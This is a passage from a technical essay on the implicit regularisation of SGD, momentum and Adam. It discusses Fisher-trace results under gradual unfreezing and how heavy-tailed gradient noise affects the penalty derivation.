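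where D is the initial distance from the minimum, h is the smallest curvature and σ² bounds the variance of the gradient noise. With h = 0.01, a learning rate of 0.1 reduces the first term to 0.7% of its initial value in 5,000 steps, while a rate of 0.01 leaves 61%. The noise term is ten times larger at the higher rate, which is a reason to lower the rate near the end.

For pretraining, this suggests choosing the learning rate and batch size for speed and stability rather than for implicit regularisation. When training and test loss already agree, a lower Fisher trace has little room to improve test accuracy. The evidence comes from models far smaller than current ones, although the argument about fresh data does not depend on model size. The penalty can still help when a model trains for many epochs on a small dataset, as in some fine-tuning.

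### Momentum

Momentum appears to strengthen the effect. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* gives the modified flow for full-batch descent with momentum coefficient β. Momentum makes the total effect of each gradient 1/(1 − β) times larger, so write η′ = η/(1 − β) for the effective learning rate. The modified loss is then

L + (η′/4) · (1 + β)/(1 − β) · ‖∇L‖²

With the common momentum coefficient β = 0.9, the penalty is 19 times as strong as for plain gradient descent at the same effective learning rate. *Implicit Regularization of Mini-Batch Training in Graph Neural Networks* (May 2026) cites this factor as an explanation for momentum's better test accuracy.

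For small batches the factor matters much less, because it does not apply to the noise term. That term arises because shuffling removes the pairs of steps in which a minibatch's gradient would be affected by an earlier update from the same minibatch. If an epoch is much longer than the 1/(1 − β) steps over which momentum retains a gradient, then by the time a minibatch returns in a later epoch, its earlier gradient has had its full effect, η′ times its size, whatever β is. The noise term is therefore (η′/4B)Γ, the same as for plain SGD at the effective rate.

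Suppose again that ‖∇L‖² is 1 and Γ is 1,000. With a batch of 10, the ratio of the ‖∇L‖² part of the penalty to the Γ part is 1 to 100 for plain SGD and 19 to 100 with momentum, so momentum raises the total by only 18%. With a batch of 10,000, momentum makes the total about 17 times larger. Momentum should therefore act mostly like a larger learning rate in small-batch training. The stability results of Andreyev and colleagues support this, since with small batches the limit on batch sharpness also depends on η and β only through η′.

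### Adam

Adam, the optimiser behind most language models, divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of how large its gradients have been. It keeps one running average of gradients, with coefficient β, and another of squared gradients, with coefficient ρ. For full-batch training, *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* derives the modified loss

L + (η/2) [(1 + β)/(1 − β) − (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)] ‖∇L‖₁

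where ‖∇L‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. With the usual β = 0.9 and ρ = 0.999, the bracket is 19 − 1,999 = −1,980. The extra term is negative, so it rewards large gradients, and a larger learning rate strengthens the reward.

The sign of the effect comes from the memory in Adam's running average of squared gradients. As the parameters move to a region with smaller gradients, the average still includes older, larger ones, so Adam divides by too much and takes shorter steps. This slows movement that shrinks the gradient. The effect disappears once the gradient's entries fall well below the small constant that Adam adds to avoid dividing by zero. Adam then behaves like gradient descent with momentum, and the ordinary penalty on ‖∇L‖² returns.

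The paper tested the prediction by training a ResNet-50 and other image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with full-batch Adam until they fitted the training set almost perfectly. Raising ρ increased the gradient norm and lowered test accuracy, while raising β had the opposite effect. The experiments varied β and ρ and avoided values far apart, because those cause loss spikes that no smooth flow can follow. They therefore do not directly show that a larger learning rate harms Adam. The paper also notes that transformers often do better with Adam than with SGD, which a harmful bias alone would not explain.

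The paper's main theorem also covers minibatches, but the correction then depends on the whole recent sequence of gradients, and the paper leaves interpreting it to future work. In May 2026, the graph-network study still described the implicit regulariser of minibatch Adam as an open problem.

In that study, the researchers also trained a network to classify products in a large graph, where links join related products. In each epoch they split the graph at random into groups and dropped the links between groups. One version updated the parameters after each group, as in ordinary minibatch training. The other added up the gradients of all groups and made a single update, which removes the noise penalty but still drops the links. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

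| Training | SGD | SGD with momentum | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole graph, one update per epoch | 72.04 | 78.89 | 80.08 |
| Random groups, one update per epoch | 70.94 | 76.84 | 83.01 |
| Random groups, one update per group | 77.70 | 82.60 | 83.15 |

Updating after each group added 6.8 points for SGD and 5.8 with momentum, but only 0.14 for Adam, which is within the uncertainty of the averages. For this network, the results fit better with a penalty that has almost no effect under Adam, though the study interprets them as a sign that the penalty persists. Adam's gain came from dropping links instead.

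The gains for SGD don't isolate the penalty's effect either, because updating after each group gives several times as many updates per epoch, and SGD may have trained too little without them.

The image-classification evidence that large learning rates lower the Fisher trace comes almost entirely from SGD, so it may not carry over to Adam.

### Test data of a different kind

In Liu and Gurevych's experiments, gradual unfreezing, which releases frozen layers block by block, raised the Fisher trace early in training, yet accuracy on corrupted images still improved. In *FUN with Fisher* (2023), Liu, Pfeiffer and colleagues had already raised the trace on purpose. They adapted two multilingual language models, mBERT and XLM-R, to a task using only English examples, then tested them in other languages. They trained only small added modules called adapters and, at each stage, unfroze the adapter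 with the highest Fisher trace.

The table shows accuracy in per cent for both studies. Familiar data means clean images or English text, and shifted data means corrupted images or text in other languages.

| Model and task | Familiar, standard | Familiar, unfreezing | Shifted, standard | Shifted, unfreezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 93.32 | 93.02 | 72.36 | 73.56 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 71.07 | 70.78 | 45.10 | 45.82 |
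| mBERT, sentence inference | 82.05 | 81.70 | 57.78 | 61.36 |
| XLM-R, sentence inference | 84.31 | 84.72 | 73.31 | 73.13 |

Accuracy on shifted data rose in three of the four cases, and accuracy on familiar data barely changed. The gains on images were about as large as the spread between runs. For mBERT, releasing the adapters in a random order reached 59.87%, so more than half of the gain came from gradual release rather than from choosing the highest trace. Releasing them from the bottom layer upwards reduced accuracy in other languages to 55.67% but left English accuracy at 81.43%, so the difference would not have shown up in a test on familiar data.

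These experiments only weakly contradict the thesis. Both studies tried more than one learning rate, and Liu and Gurevych found that unfreezing still helped on corrupted images at a tenth of their original rate. But the comparison was between unfreezing and standard training, which does not test whether large steps lower the trace. Liu and colleagues also point out that Jastrzębski and colleagues studied familiar test data and used learning rates that were too small, whereas adapters need large rates and a different optimiser.

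Both studies also averaged the trace over the trainable parameters. In a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, the final layer has 5,130 of about 11 million parameters. If only that layer is trainable, the average per parameter can be high while the sum is low. For the same parameter values, the trace over a few layers cannot exceed the trace over all of them, because no term in the sum is negative.

Liu and Gurevych found that early in training with gradual unfreezing, the final layer's minibatch gradients were more closely aligned with the full gradient than in standard training. This would be expected if gradient noise were lower relative to the gradient, so the thesis would predict a benefit.

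Given these results, the claim that a lower trace improves test accuracy has support only for test data like the training data. In Kamber and Parhi's sequence models, large learning rates themselves led to worse results on sequences longer than those in training, which is a stronger reason for caution about large rates.

### Gradients with heavy tails

The derivation of the penalty requires a finite Γ. If the share of examples with a gradient longer than x falls off as x⁻ᵃ, with a at most 2, the variance over all possible examples is infinite, so the formula is undefined for that population.

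On a finite training set, Γ then grows roughly as N^(2/a − 1). With a = 1.5, a training set 100 times as large has a Γ about 4.6 times as large. For the same a, the typical error of a minibatch gradient shrinks as B^(−1/3) instead of B^(−1/2), so halving the error takes a batch eight times as large instead of four times. The ratio η/B therefore no longer captures the combined effect of learning rate and batch size.

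Even with finite variance, a few extreme examples can make Γ misleading. Suppose one of 10,000 examples has a gradient of length 1,000 and the others have gradients of length 1 in unrelated directions. That example contributes 100 of Γ's total of about 101. With a batch of 100, 99 out of every 100 updates do not include it, and their squared noise is about 0.02, although Γ/B is 1.01. The remaining update uses a batch gradient of length about 10, and the Taylor expansion is least reliable for that large step.

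For image classifiers, the variance is always finite. Under cross-entropy, the squared length of the output gradient is at most 2, and the Jacobian is also bounded when pixel values are bounded and the weights are fixed. In a regression task with unbounded targets, the variance may be infinite. A classifier's Jacobian can still be far larger for some images than for others, which would make Γ hard to estimate from a sample.

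Gradient clipping, which Geiping and colleagues used, limits the influence of such examples. But the derivation of the penalty assumes that every update uses the unclipped gradient, so the formula does not describe clipped training either. The Gaussian model of D'Angelo and colleagues is similarly limited, because it matches only the mean and covariance of the noise. One could test whether heavy tails matter in practice by measuring Γ at the same parameters on training sets of increasing size and checking whether it levels off.
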